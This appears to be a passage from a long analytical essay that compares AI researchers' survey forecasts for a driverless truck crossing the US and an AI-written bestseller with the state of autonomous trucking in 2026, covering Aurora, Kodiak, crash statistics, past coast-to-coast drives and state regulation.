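Portfolio reports that the fourth survey drew 2,052 replies from 19,874 invitations, and that 1,580 remained after people invited by mistake were removed. Staff at the leading AI companies, who build the most advanced systems, are probably also underrepresented, because the surveys recruit researchers through their publications and these companies publish less than they used to. The effect on the book date is hard to judge, because these staff know more about what the models can do but also have reasons to be enthusiastic about them.

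### Two ways of asking

Every timing question in these surveys came in two versions. In the fixed-probability version, researchers said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year version, they said how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The versions are logically equivalent, so someone who thinks a machine has an even chance of writing a bestseller within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance and "50%" when asked about 20 years.

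In practice, people give later dates when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year when it reaches a given probability. In the 2023 survey, the wait for an even chance of machines doing every task was 17 years among researchers who got the fixed-probability version and 34 years among those who got the fixed-year version. The 2016 survey shows a smaller effect in the same direction. Grace and colleagues modelled the logarithm of each respondent's expected wait and found a coefficient of −0.34 for the fixed-probability version, which means waits about 29% shorter than those of otherwise similar respondents (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71).

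No one has established which version produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combine the two. The published dates for the truck and the book therefore mix answers from two groups who may have disagreed considerably. This makes a change of a year or two between surveys hard to interpret, but the change of about 20 years for the bestseller is too large to dismiss, especially as every survey used both versions.

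The distinction between tasks and occupations has an even larger effect. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks, yet in 2023 researchers expected full automation of occupations almost 70 years after full automation of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. This complicates comparing the dates for the truck and the book, because they asked about truck driving as an occupation and writing the book as a task. If people give later dates when asked about occupations, the 2023 forecast for the truck may have been later than it would have been for a single drive. But the 2016 survey asked the questions in the same way, and researchers then expected the truck 22 years before the book, so the difference in format cannot explain why the order later reversed.

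### The forecasts and what happened

By late 2026, driverless trucks were carrying commercial freight on some American highways, but people still drove almost all of the country's trucks. Many machine-written books were on sale. People still disagreed about whether AI had been used in writing the bestseller "Daggermouth".

Neither outcome shows how good the forecasts were. A 50% date of 2027 means that the researchers thought the event as likely to happen after 2027 as before, so they would not be wrong if human truckers still had the advantage in 2028. Judging their calibration would require checking many such forecasts to see whether about half the events happened by their dates. The book forecast is even harder to score because it concerns what a well-funded laboratory could do, even if none tries.

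By 2023 the surveyed researchers had abandoned 2049 as their forecast for the bestseller and become less optimistic about the truck. Their 2016 answers suggest they were also too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected a machine to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates, which was almost the same wait as for the bestseller. AI systems have since won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That contest is for school pupils, so the achievement isn't quite the same, but it makes 2050 look much too late for the Putnam.

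The surveys record which tasks experts found hard for machines, and how that changed. In 2016 they expected machines to drive trucks within the next decade and to write popular fiction around the middle of the century. Chess had already shown that a task can be hard for the machines of a particular year without requiring general intelligence. The later date for fiction therefore didn't make the book test a much better sign of general intelligence, though a reader of Yitz's post who knew the forecasts could easily have thought it did.

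Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people 34 years after they could do a truck driver's job and 12 years after they could write a bestseller. They evidently did not think that either achievement required a machine that could do everything. This is weak evidence about AGI, because most definitions of AGI require far less than outperforming people at every task.

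The dates are closer together for a less demanding milestone. On the website Metaculus, people forecast when the first general AI system will appear and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The 2031 median is close to the date researchers gave in 2023 for a bestseller, though it comes from a different group answering a different question. Even if both events happened in 2031, that would not show that writing the book required a general system.

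### The Marcus and Brundage bet

In 2023 each respondent could claim $50 for completing the survey, regardless of how accurate their forecasts were, whereas people who bet can lose money by being overconfident. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks for AI to manage by the end of 2027. One is to write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human involvement. Others are to write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and draft persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.

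A panel of judges will decide the result. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds of ten to one, Brundage breaks even on average only if his probability p of winning satisfies

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. It would be a mistake to read this as his exact opinion. The money goes to charity either way, and he may have thought a public argument about the tasks worth some expected loss.

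It is even weaker evidence of how confident he is about the books. He can win the bet even if AI fails at two tasks, so he could consistently think that Pulitzer-calibre writing by 2027 is unlikely. To win without the books, he would need AI to manage at least eight of the other nine tasks, which include the Nobel-calibre discoveries and the screenplays.

The book task also differs from Yitz's in that judges assess the quality of the writing, and sales do not matter. Its condition of "little or no human involvement" is close to Yitz's one-paragraph prompt. The judges can read a manuscript that no publisher would accept, which removes the main obstacle unrelated to the machine's ability. But settling the bet requires agreement on what Pulitzer calibre means, whereas anybody can look up a bestseller list. A formulaic thriller could pass Yitz's test and fail this one, and a fine novel that sold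 3,000 copies could do the reverse. None of the ten tasks involves driving.

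## Driverless trucks in commercial service

Aurora Innovation, a self-driving vehicle company based in Pittsburgh, began hauling freight on Texas highways without a driver in spring 2025. Its trucks drive long stretches of interstate between freight terminals, which is only part of a trucker's job but most of what the truck test requires.

### How an automated truck drives

Many times a second, the software in an automated truck reads the sensors, works out where the truck is, predicts what nearby vehicles will do, picks a path, and sends commands to the steering, engine and brakes.

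Cameras detect colour and writing, such as brake lights and road signs, but work poorly in glare and darkness. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It measures distance and speed well, even in fog, but produces a coarse image. Lidar does much the same with laser light and produces a detailed three-dimensional image. Developers usually fit all three, because when one kind of sensor works poorly, another often still works. Aurora had to test its trucks in dust storms before opening a route to El Paso, and its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* reports that its combined sensors have twice the range of cameras in dense dust.

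Aurora's lidar sends out a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls in a known pattern. The unit compares the returning light with the outgoing light to measure an object's distance and, because motion shifts the frequency, its speed towards or away from the truck. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives the newest version a range of one kilometre, enough for "more than 34 seconds to react" at highway speed. That figure is right for a stationary object, since a truck at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres a second. A loaded truck at that speed needs about 160 metres to stop on a dry road, so the range leaves a wide margin. But a maximum range doesn't show how reliably the software can recognise a strip of black tyre on black asphalt from that far away.

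The truck's position must also be measured more precisely than ordinary satellite navigation allows, because an error of two metres could put it in the wrong lane. The software does this by matching what the sensors detect to a detailed stored map. When Aurora announced its February 2026 software, it explained that a person drives a new route once by hand, and its algorithms then label much of the map with little or no human help. This preparation still breaks the strict reading of the truck test, but a single survey drive is a fairly small advantage compared with the mapping behind Google's early car.

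Predicting other vehicles' movements is harder than measuring them because drivers have choices. A car on an entry ramp might speed up and merge ahead of the truck or drop in behind it, so the software estimates the likelihood of each and updates it as the car moves. It then compares possible paths for the truck over the next few seconds, rejects those that risk a collision, and favours smooth, legal ones among the rest. Financial Express, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes one driverless truck on Interstate 45 that let cars merge and another that changed lanes to give a truck on the shoulder more room, both of which are second nature to a competent trucker.

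Driverless trucks carry backup systems so that a broken part does not leave them without brakes or steering. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the engineering firm Roush installs redundant systems in Aurora's newest trucks. If something goes wrong, the truck should pull over to a safe place by itself and continue when it can. Engineers call this safe stop a minimal-risk condition. It is less risky than driving on, but a 40-ton truck stopped on a narrow shoulder at night is still a hazard.

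### Where and when the truck may drive

A developer approves its system for an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it may operate. Aurora's trucks are Level 4 vehicles, which need no human backup inside their domain but cannot drive outside it. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits.

Each major release of Aurora's software has added routes or conditions in which its trucks can drive themselves. The first covered Dallas to Houston by day, the second added night driving, and the third added El Paso. The fourth, in February 2026, added Phoenix along with rain, fog and heavy wind. In 2025, weather had constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time. Human truckers also stop for ice storms, but few could keep their jobs if weather constrained them that often. In May 2026 Aurora was still validating its system for heavier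 rain and the full range of highway roadworks.

Developers decide whether a system is ready for its domain by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to run without a driver. They start with a broad claim, such as that the truck is acceptably safe between Dallas and Houston, and divide it into narrower claims that engineers can support with tests, analysis or records. One narrower claim might be that the truck can still stop after losing its main brake controller. Aurora ran more than four million tests before clearing the February release.

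The developer writes the safety case and also decides when it is complete, so outside review matters. Lockridge reports that a firm called Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case and found it, in Aurora's words, "well-structured, substantively aligned with leading industry best practices, and actively maintained". This is a favourable judgement of how Aurora argues its case and keeps its evidence current, but it does not measure how often the trucks crash.

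### Aurora's record

When Aurora (2025) announced its service on 1 May 2025, its trucks had driven 1,200 miles between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Soon afterwards, the manufacturer Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora told Lockridge's magazine, Heavy Duty Trucking, that there was no safety or technical problem, and that the observer only monitored the trip and would help if the truck broke down. For more than a year afterwards, trucks that Aurora called "driverless" could have an observer in the driver's seat.

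Aurora's early driverless trucks between Fort Worth and Phoenix almost certainly had a person in the driver's seat who wasn't driving. Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, described the route in early 2026 as completed "without a human driver behind the wheel". In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter*, dated 11 February 2026, Aurora reported that it had validated driverless operations over the 1,000 miles, but that trucks able to run without the "partner-requested observer" were still to come. It launched its second-generation trucks, with nobody in the front seats, in July 2026 and started them on the Dallas–Houston route, so a Phoenix trip with an empty driver's seat would have to be later than that.

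Both readings of the truck test allow an observer of this kind. The Phoenix route is the most relevant part of Aurora's record because it covers well over a third of the distance between the coasts. Aurora (2024) put the journey at more than 15 hours. American rules require a trucker to take a half-hour break after eight hours of driving and a 10-hour rest after 11. A lone driver would therefore take about 25½ hours to complete a 15-hour drive, so the driverless truck saves roughly 40% of the time. It saves this time because it doesn't have to stop for rest, and would do so even if it drove slightly worse than a person.

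Aurora counts each direction as a separate route, and it counts Fort Worth–Phoenix in addition to its two halves. The ten routes it announced in February 2026 ran in both directions between five pairs of cities: Dallas–Houston, Fort Worth–El Paso, El Paso–Phoenix, Fort Worth–Phoenix and Dallas–Laredo. The trucks to Laredo had safety drivers until Aurora validated that pair at the end of March. By May the network had 12 routes, but the two between Dallas and Oklahoma City were still supervised, which leaves ten driverless routes for the summer of 2026.

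Reports of the fleet's size are harder to reconcile. Jacobs reported 30 trucks, ten of them driverless, and the Wall Street Journal was still reporting 30 in October, according to Financial Express. Aurora said that it had five driverless trucks in October 2025 and ten in December, and that it reduced that number in early 2026 to free trucks for validating new routes. Jacobs's figure of ten was therefore probably out of date within weeks. The figure of 30 seems to cover all of Aurora's self-driving trucks, including those with safety drivers.

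The mileage supports this. The table uses the totals that Aurora announced, so the monthly averages are rough.

| Period | Driverless miles added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late April to early October 2025 | 100,000 | About 19,000 |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 150,000 | About 43,000 |
| January to April 2026 | 120,000 | About 40,000 |
| April to end of June 2026 | Nearly 70,000 | About 28,000 |
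| July to 8 October 2026 | At least 60,000 | About 18,000 or more |

Aurora wrote in May that the driverless trucks it ran for the carrier Werner were averaging more than 4,000 miles a week each. At that pace, one or two trucks could have driven all of Aurora's driverless miles that summer, so the company evidently did not have 30 trucks working full time without drivers. Its total driverless mileage passed 500,000 in October, but while Aurora was moving to its new trucks, the total was growing more slowly than it had the previous winter.

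Aurora intends to grow much faster. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that on 28 October the company told shareholders it had built more than 20 driverless trucks that were about to join the fleet, expected to reach 20 a week in early December, and would have 200 in operation by the end of the year. That target looked very hard to meet. If the 20 were on top of the existing 30, Aurora needed another 150 in about nine weeks, and four weeks at the December rate would supply only 80. Hardware delays and quality checks had also already slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

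Aurora's accounts suggest that the trucks are not yet cheaper than human drivers, which was half of what the surveyed researchers had to forecast. In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora earned $1 million from freight, including loads with safety drivers, and spent $6 million providing the service. Its total operating loss was $244 million, mostly because of research and development. Companies in the industry expect driverless trucks to compete on cost by 2028, according to the Wall Street Journal report. The truck test sets no limit on cost, so a driverless truck can pass even if it costs more than a human driver.

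### Kodiak, Volvo and Waabi

Kodiak, a Californian company, had driverless trucks in paid service before Aurora did. Since December 2024, its trucks have carried loads for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of West Texas, with nobody in the cab. They run largely on private oilfield roads, so Aurora can still claim to have been first on public roads. Truck News' *Kodiak begins autonomous freight hauling with Roehl Transport* reports that this fleet grew from 20 trucks to 28 in early 2026 and logged more than 23,500 hours of paid driverless operation in three months.

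Kodiak's total is far more driverless time than Aurora had on the highway. The 120,000 miles that Aurora added between January and April would take about 2,000 hours at 60 miles an hour. But Kodiak's hours may include waiting and loading, and oilfield trucks drive more slowly and meet less traffic, so the totals are weak evidence of which system drives better. Kodiak's hours do show that a truck can work for long periods with nobody in it, not even in the back seat.

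Kodiak was further behind on public highways. In April 2026 it began making four round trips a week between Dallas and Houston for the carrier Roehl Transport, and it said it would launch driverless long-haul service by the end of the year (Kodiak, 2026). In September it added a 435-mile route from Dallas to Laredo. The company said a safety driver was still behind the wheel on that route (The Trucker, *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*). A late-September item in Lockridge's magazine reported that the trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control.

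Kodiak measures its progress by the percentage of claims and evidence in its safety case that are materially complete, which reached 96% at the end of September. This percentage doesn't measure how safe the truck is, and the remaining 4% could take more than 4% of the work, because engineers may finish the hardest claims last. In the autumn Kodiak was still planning its highway launch, with a deadline of the end of December, so its long-haul trips up to then belong with the supervised runs.

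Volvo and Waabi are also testing or deploying heavy automated trucks in southern states, according to Financial Express. Volvo's record partly overlaps with Aurora's, because Volvo builds trucks around Aurora's system and its autonomous division uses that system on the supervised Dallas–Oklahoma City route. Several Volvo trucks with Aurora's equipment had come off a pilot line by May 2026, and Volvo planned to build hundreds in 2027. Waabi, a Canadian company, develops its own driving software and relies heavily on simulation to train and test it.

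### The people who still help

Although Aurora's newest trucks have nobody in front, a member of its roadside assistance team may ride in the rear seat on some trips. Aurora says this person collects feedback and can help with a breakdown, but does not drive or supervise. If the passenger got out to repair the truck, the trip would fail a strict reading of the test. Aurora was arranging for ordinary breakdown services to do this work by the end of 2026, which would remove the objection.

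Companies also support their trucks remotely. Texas requires operators to give emergency services a plan that explains how to contact the vehicle's support team and get the truck safely off the road. Remote staff at driverless-vehicle companies can typically view the camera feeds and advise the software without steering. Neither a total of driverless miles nor Aurora's record of 100% on-time delivery shows how often they do this, since a truck can arrive on time with remote help. An outsider would need a log of every remote intervention to judge a crossing on the strict reading.

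Some of the remaining gaps concern communication with other people. Al Bayan's *شاحنات بلا سائق تغزو طرق أميركا.. والأغرب أنها «أكثر تهذيباً»*, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that, according to Aurora, its trucks cannot sound the horn by themselves and do not need to. Working out when a truck should use the horn, such as when a tired driver drifts towards the trailer, would presumably take much longer than connecting it. Human truckers also have to follow a police officer's hand signals and explain themselves at an inspection.

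When a truck stops, American rules require the driver to set out three warning devices within ten minutes, two of them about 100 feet from the vehicle. A driverless truck cannot do this itself. In October 2026 federal regulators allowed driverless operators to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* reports an objection from the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, that the beacons may be useless if the truck is on its side. The regulators replied that warning triangles also fall over, and that they had no data showing that beacons fail more often.

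In the spring of 2026 Aurora had only recently begun supervised tests of using weigh stations and refuelling at truck stops. Its trucks could handle some city driving, including seven miles of streets between the highway and its Houston terminal, but human drivers usually made the final deliveries. Aurora was preparing to serve customers' yards. One planned service would run more than 20 hours a day, carrying sand 60 miles from a mine to a depot at Midland, Texas, with about 12 of those miles off the interstate.

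### What half a million miles can show about safety

Aurora (2026) reported "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" over its first 250,000 driverless miles, and the company repeated the claim at 370,000 miles in May. This wording does not rule out collisions that someone else caused, or collisions whose cause Aurora and the other driver dispute. It is safer to say that Aurora has reported no crash that it considers its software's fault. Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025) quotes the truckers' association's complaint that "mostly voluntary" federal reporting leaves the public "in the dark" about such systems. The association also has jobs to protect, but its complaint is reasonable, because outsiders cannot check who caused a crash without knowing the details.

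Even a perfect record would prove little at this mileage. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of having none in m miles is

P(no crashes) = e^(−λm)

The 95% upper bound is the crash rate that would produce a clean record 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ m, or about 3 ÷ m, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 370,000 miles, the upper bound is about 8 crashes per million miles. If the record stayed clean to 500,000 miles, the bound is about 6 per million.

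Kodiak cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that 5,472 people died in crashes involving heavy trucks in 2023. Heavy trucks in the US travel a little over 300 billion miles a year, so this is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. Some crashes kill more than one person, so a reasonable estimate of the fatal crash rate is 1.5 per 100 million miles, or 0.015 per million. The upper bound on that rate from Aurora's half a million miles is 400 times as high.

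Human drivers would average 0.0075 fatal crashes over the same distance, so they would have more than a 99% chance of having none. A fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a 93% chance of having none, and one a hundred times as deadly would have a 47% chance. The absence of deaths so far is good news, but it is very weak evidence of how safely the trucks drive.

The distance needed to demonstrate an improvement depends on how large the improvement is. By the rule of three, a system with no fatal crashes must drive 200 million miles (3 ÷ 0.015 per million miles) to show that its rate is below the human one. But a system twice as safe as human drivers would have an average of 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance, and only a 22% chance of having none. For such a system to have an 80% chance of demonstrating its advantage, the test must be long enough for human drivers to have about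 20 fatal crashes. If the system has 12 or fewer, the tester can be 95% confident that it is safer.

The last two columns of the table compare Aurora's target of 200 trucks for the end of 2026 with its target of 30,000 for 2030. Both columns use an assumed 225,000 miles a year per truck, the pace Aurora claims for its Werner trucks.

| What the fleet has to demonstrate | Miles needed | With 200 trucks | With 30,000 trucks |
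|---|---|---|---|
| A fatal-crash rate below the human one, with no fatal crashes | 200 million | 4.4 years | 11 days |
| The same, for a system twice as safe as people | 1.3 billion | 30 years | 10 weeks |
| The same, for a system 20% safer than people | 9.6 billion | About 210 years | 17 months |

If Aurora reaches its 2030 target, the public will learn within months whether driverless trucks kill fewer people than trucks with human drivers, but only once tens of thousands of them are on the road. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they give an earlier answer. American police record roughly half a million crashes involving large trucks each year, or about 1.6 per million miles. A fleet that drove about 1.9 million miles without any such crash could show that its rate is lower. It would have to count every crash, regardless of who caused it, because the human figure does.

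The comparison also has to use similar roads. Interstates have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads, so a truck that stays on them should beat the national average even with a mediocre driver. Aurora's driverless trucks also avoided much of the bad weather in 2025. Their 500,000 miles combine several versions of the software, and the second-generation hardware had operated without a driver only since July. An old version's good record is evidence about a new version only if the changes didn't make the truck worse.

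Kodiak also cites federal statistics attributing more than 85% of truck crashes to human driver error. Automation would not necessarily prevent that share of crashes, because some of the errors may be made by drivers of other vehicles, who will still be on the road, and software makes mistakes too. Nauto, a firm that assesses driving risk, gave Kodiak a score of 98 out of 100, which tied for the highest among more than 1,000 commercial fleets. Such scores are useful while crashes are too few to measure safety directly, but only to the extent that they predict crashes for machines as well as for people.

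### Specialised systems and general-purpose models

Aurora calls its software "generalized", meaning that skills learned on one highway carry over to others. It attributes this partly to the "self-similarity" of the interstates, whose lanes, ramps and signs look much the same in Texas as in Arizona. The route between Dallas and Laredo provides some evidence for the claim. Aurora validated its more than 400 miles, through Waco, Austin and San Antonio, within six weeks of the first supervised runs there. The company also designed the system to drive passenger cars.

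This is generalisation within driving, somewhere between Chollet's local and broad kinds. The software still needs a map and a round of validation before it may drive a new road by itself, and Aurora does not suggest that it could do an unrelated task such as writing a letter. Because the system is specialised, even a perfect drive across America would barely raise the probability that it is an AGI.

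Some researchers have instead started with general-purpose models, trained on images and text about many subjects, and fine-tuned them on recordings of driving to turn camera images into a path for the vehicle. Waymo's EMMA, first described in 2024, is built on Google's Gemini and outputs the car's future positions as text. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, produces a short written chain of reasoning along with the path. Researchers hope that general knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving records, such as a sofa sliding off a pickup, because the model may need fewer examples of them.

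Speed and reliability are the main difficulties. A large model takes time to produce an answer, and a truck on the highway travels 29 metres each second. Language models also sometimes give confident answers that are wrong, and the reasoning they write down may not be what determined the path they chose. When their developers introduced them, EMMA and Alpamayo-R1 were research models for cars, far from ready to drive a 40-ton truck in commercial service.

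A model fine-tuned for driving may also lose some of its broad abilities. To treat its performance in the truck test as evidence of AGI, a judge would have to examine the version installed in the truck, because an earlier version's success at other tasks would show only what the model could do before fine-tuning.

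## Crossing from coast to coast

In 2026 driverless freight routes connected cities in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, but none reached the East or West Coast. Automated vehicles have crossed the country since 1995, always with somebody aboard who could take over. By early November 2026 nobody had publicly reported a truck crossing without a driver, even one with an observer in the cab.

### Thirty years of supervised crossings

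On 23 July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University left Pittsburgh for San Diego in a Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5. A camera below the rear-view mirror filmed the road. A program called RALPH used lane markings, road edges and ruts to find the centre of the lane, then turned the steering wheel with a motor. According to Jochem's own figures, published in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015), the van drove itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%.

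The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so it is generous to say the vehicle "drove itself". They also had to steer at times, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) attributes to new road surfaces without lane markings, low sun and shadows.

The system cost less than $20,000, ran on one computer about as powerful as an office PC of the time, and had no road maps. If it could steer 98% of the way across America, most interstate steering takes very little intelligence. The percentage of miles a system drives is therefore a poor measure of its intelligence, since the difficult judgements may all fall in the remaining 2%.

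Twenty years later Delphi, a car-parts manufacturer, sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York. It covered nearly 3,400 miles in nine days, with 99% of the distance in what the company called fully automated mode. Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* describes two interventions, one in a construction zone where traffic was weaving and one when the car would not move into a busy left lane. The other 1% is about 34 miles, which is a lot for two interventions, so people probably drove other stretches too.

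The table includes these two cars and the later crossings. Its last column shows whether each crossing passes the lenient reading of the truck test, which allows a safety driver but requires the system to do all the highway driving. Every crossing fails the strict reading because each had a person aboard who drove or supervised.

| Vehicle | Route | Miles | Share driven by the system | Interventions | Person at the wheel | Lenient reading |
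|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navlab 5 minivan, 1995 | Pittsburgh to San Diego | 2,849 | 98.2%, steering only | Several; 52 miles by hand | Researcher | Fails; not a truck |
| Delphi Audi, 2015 | San Francisco to New York | Nearly 3,400 | 99% | Two described | Driver | Fails; not a truck |
| Embark truck, 2018 | Los Angeles to Jacksonville | 2,400 | Nearly all highway driving | Undisclosed | Professional driver | Narrowly fails |
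| Plus truck, 2019 | Tulare to Quakertown | 2,800 | All but breaks and refuelling, by the company's account | None claimed | Safety driver | Passes if the claim is true |
| Kodiak truck, 2022 | San Francisco Bay Area to Jacksonville | Part of a 5,600-mile loop | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Safety drivers, in turns | Unclear |
| Tesla Model 3, 2025 | Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach | 2,732 | All, by the owner's account | None claimed | Owner | Not a truck |
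| Tesla car, 2026 | Los Angeles to New York | About 2,800 by the shortest route | All, by the team's account | None claimed | Team member | Not a truck |
| Kratos truck, 2026 | Charlotte to San Diego | Undisclosed | Follows a truck that a person drives | Undisclosed | Safety rider aboard | Fails |

Embark's system handled nearly all of the highway driving, according to Transport Topics' *Embark Self-Driving Truck Completes Coast-to-Coast Test Run*. Alex Rodrigues, the chief executive, said that the driver regularly went hours without being involved, and then was usually involved for only a few seconds. Quimby (2018), in *Embark completes 5-day trip across the U.S. in a self-driving semi*, reports that the company did not answer when asked whether its driver had ever taken control on the crossing. The truck pulled an empty trailer, which Yitz's wording allows, and then headed back to Los Angeles,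 the direction Yitz specifies.

Plus has the best claim to a lenient pass. Its truck had a safety engineer aboard as well as the driver, and the company announced only that the truck drove itself "primarily" (Plus, 2019). Shawn Kerrigan, the chief operating officer, went further in an email to a trade publication. He claimed "zero disengagements", meaning that the safety driver never took over from the system, and said that the truck drove itself throughout apart from breaks and refuelling (quoted in FreightWaves' *Butter in tow, Plus.ai completes cross-country commercial freight run*). The truck carried a full load of butter by day and night, through roadworks and long tunnels, over 11,000 feet up in the Rockies, and along snowy roads farther east. If Kerrigan is right, a truck passed the lenient reading more than two years before Yitz proposed the test, though a log from the truck would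 be better evidence than an executive's email.

Kodiak's crossing is harder to judge. Kodiak AI (2022) announced a loop of nearly 5,600 miles from San Antonio to the San Francisco Bay Area, then to Jacksonville, and back to San Antonio, but did not report what share of the driving its system did or how many interventions there were. FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics goes lightweight on mapping for autonomous trucks* reports that safety drivers monitored the system.

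Before the trip, Kodiak mapped more than 5,400 miles of the route in a single run, recording little more than where lanes begin, divide and join. Don Burnette, its chief executive, argues that a more detailed map is worse than no map once the road changes. Mapping the route in advance would violate the strict reading of the test, although such a sparse map is fairly close to what an ordinary truck navigation system contains.

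Truck News' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment* describes a 2026 trip by Kratos, a defence company, in which an automated truck matched its steering, braking and speed to those of a human-driven truck in front. The human driver therefore made most of the decisions that the test is supposed to examine.

### Tesla owners and the problem of lucky trips

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* (2026) notes that Tesla missed this deadline and reports that David Moss, a Tesla owner, crossed the country to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, at the end of 2025. Teslarati quotes Moss's claim of "absolutely 0 disengagements of any kind", including while parking at charging stations.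 Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) calls the drive "one of the first verified" crossings of its kind.

A few weeks later Alex Roy's team completed the route that Musk had promised. The Drive's *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* reports that the car did all the driving, and notes that Moss's southern destination had let him avoid the north-east in winter. A person had to watch the road on both trips. An owner who did the same in a Tesla Cybertruck could reasonably claim to have met the lenient reading of the test, if a pickup counts as a truck.

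These drives are less impressive if many other owners have tried and failed. Suppose the software needs help once every 1,000 miles on average, at random. A 2,732-mile trip would then go without an intervention about 6.5% of the time (e^−2.73 ≈ 0.065). If 20 owners tried, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.065)^20 ≈ 74%

and the successful owner is the one most likely to tell the press.

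Moss's drive was part of a streak of more than 12,000 miles without an intervention. If the software needed one every 1,000 miles on average, the chance of driving that far without one would be about six in a million. The streak therefore suggests that the software needed help much less often than that. But Moss decided when help was necessary, so the length of the streak also depends on how patient or nervous he was.

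### Trucks with nobody aboard

The best-documented highway trip with an empty cab is much shorter than a coast-to-coast crossing. A truck belonging to the Texas company Bot Auto left north-east Houston with commercial freight at 1:16 a.m. on 29 April 2026 and reached Hutchins, just south of Dallas, at 4:57 a.m. FreightWaves' *Houston, We Have Liftoff* (2026) reports that it covered the 231 miles without a safety driver, remote operator or observer. Bot Auto claims that this was the first such commercial load on American highways, according to Fox News' *Humanless big rig completes first US freight run*.

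The truck averaged about 63 miles an hour and covered 8% of a 2,800-mile crossing. Driving in the early hours was sensible for a first attempt, but the lighter traffic made the drive easier. Aurora's 1,000-mile route to Phoenix is better evidence of endurance, even though many of its trucks carried an observer.

### Where the law allows a driverless truck

No federal safety standard has been written specifically for driverless trucks, so states have made their own rules. About 24 states, most of them in the southern half of the country, allow the trucks to run without a human operator under certain conditions, according to Al Bayan, citing the Wall Street Journal.

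Interstate 10 is the most promising route between the coasts. It runs about 2,460 miles from Jacksonville to Santa Monica, and about nine-tenths of it is in states that appear to allow driverless trucks.

| State on Interstate 10 | Approximate miles | Position of driverless trucks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 360 | Apparently legal; Aurora plans to expand there |
| Alabama and Mississippi | 145 | Apparently legal |
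| Louisiana | 275 | Apparently legal; Aurora plans to expand there |
| Texas | 880 | In commercial service on part of the road |
| New Mexico | 165 | In commercial service |
| Arizona | 390 | In commercial service as far west as Phoenix |
| California | 240 | Kodiak may test with a safety driver |

Aurora's expansion plans also include Nevada, TechSpot reports. Driverless service already reaches Phoenix, less than 400 miles from the Pacific, but the rest of the route crosses California. On 13 August 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Kodiak a permit to test heavy trucks on public roads with a safety driver aboard, according to AutoTechInsight's *Kodiak AI receives California DMV permit to test heavy-duty autonomous vehicles*.

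Under California's new rules for heavy trucks, Kodiak reportedly has to complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver before it can apply to operate without one. Ten trucks each driving 2,000 miles a week would need 25 weeks. Even if they had started on the day of the permit, they would not have finished until February 2027, and the state would then have had to consider the application. Kodiak could move faster with more trucks, or if California counted miles from other states, but a legal driverless trip to Los Angeles before the end of 2026 looked very unlikely.

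Avoiding California means finishing in Oregon or Washington. It is unclear whether either state and the mountain states on the way would allow a driverless heavy truck, so no unbroken legal route to the Pacific has been established. A company could instead send a truck with nobody aboard from Florida to the California border, then add a safety driver for the last 240 miles. That would meet the lenient reading and be a much greater achievement than any crossing so far.

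The federal government wants to make such trips easier but has not yet changed the states' role. The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026), the strategy creates no binding obligations and leaves licensing, registration and traffic law to the states. In the strategy, the department acknowledges that many federal rules were written for human drivers. Garner-Bunch's *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (2026) reported in October that the department was working to update regulations and establish a framework for automated and human-driven vehicles to share the highways.

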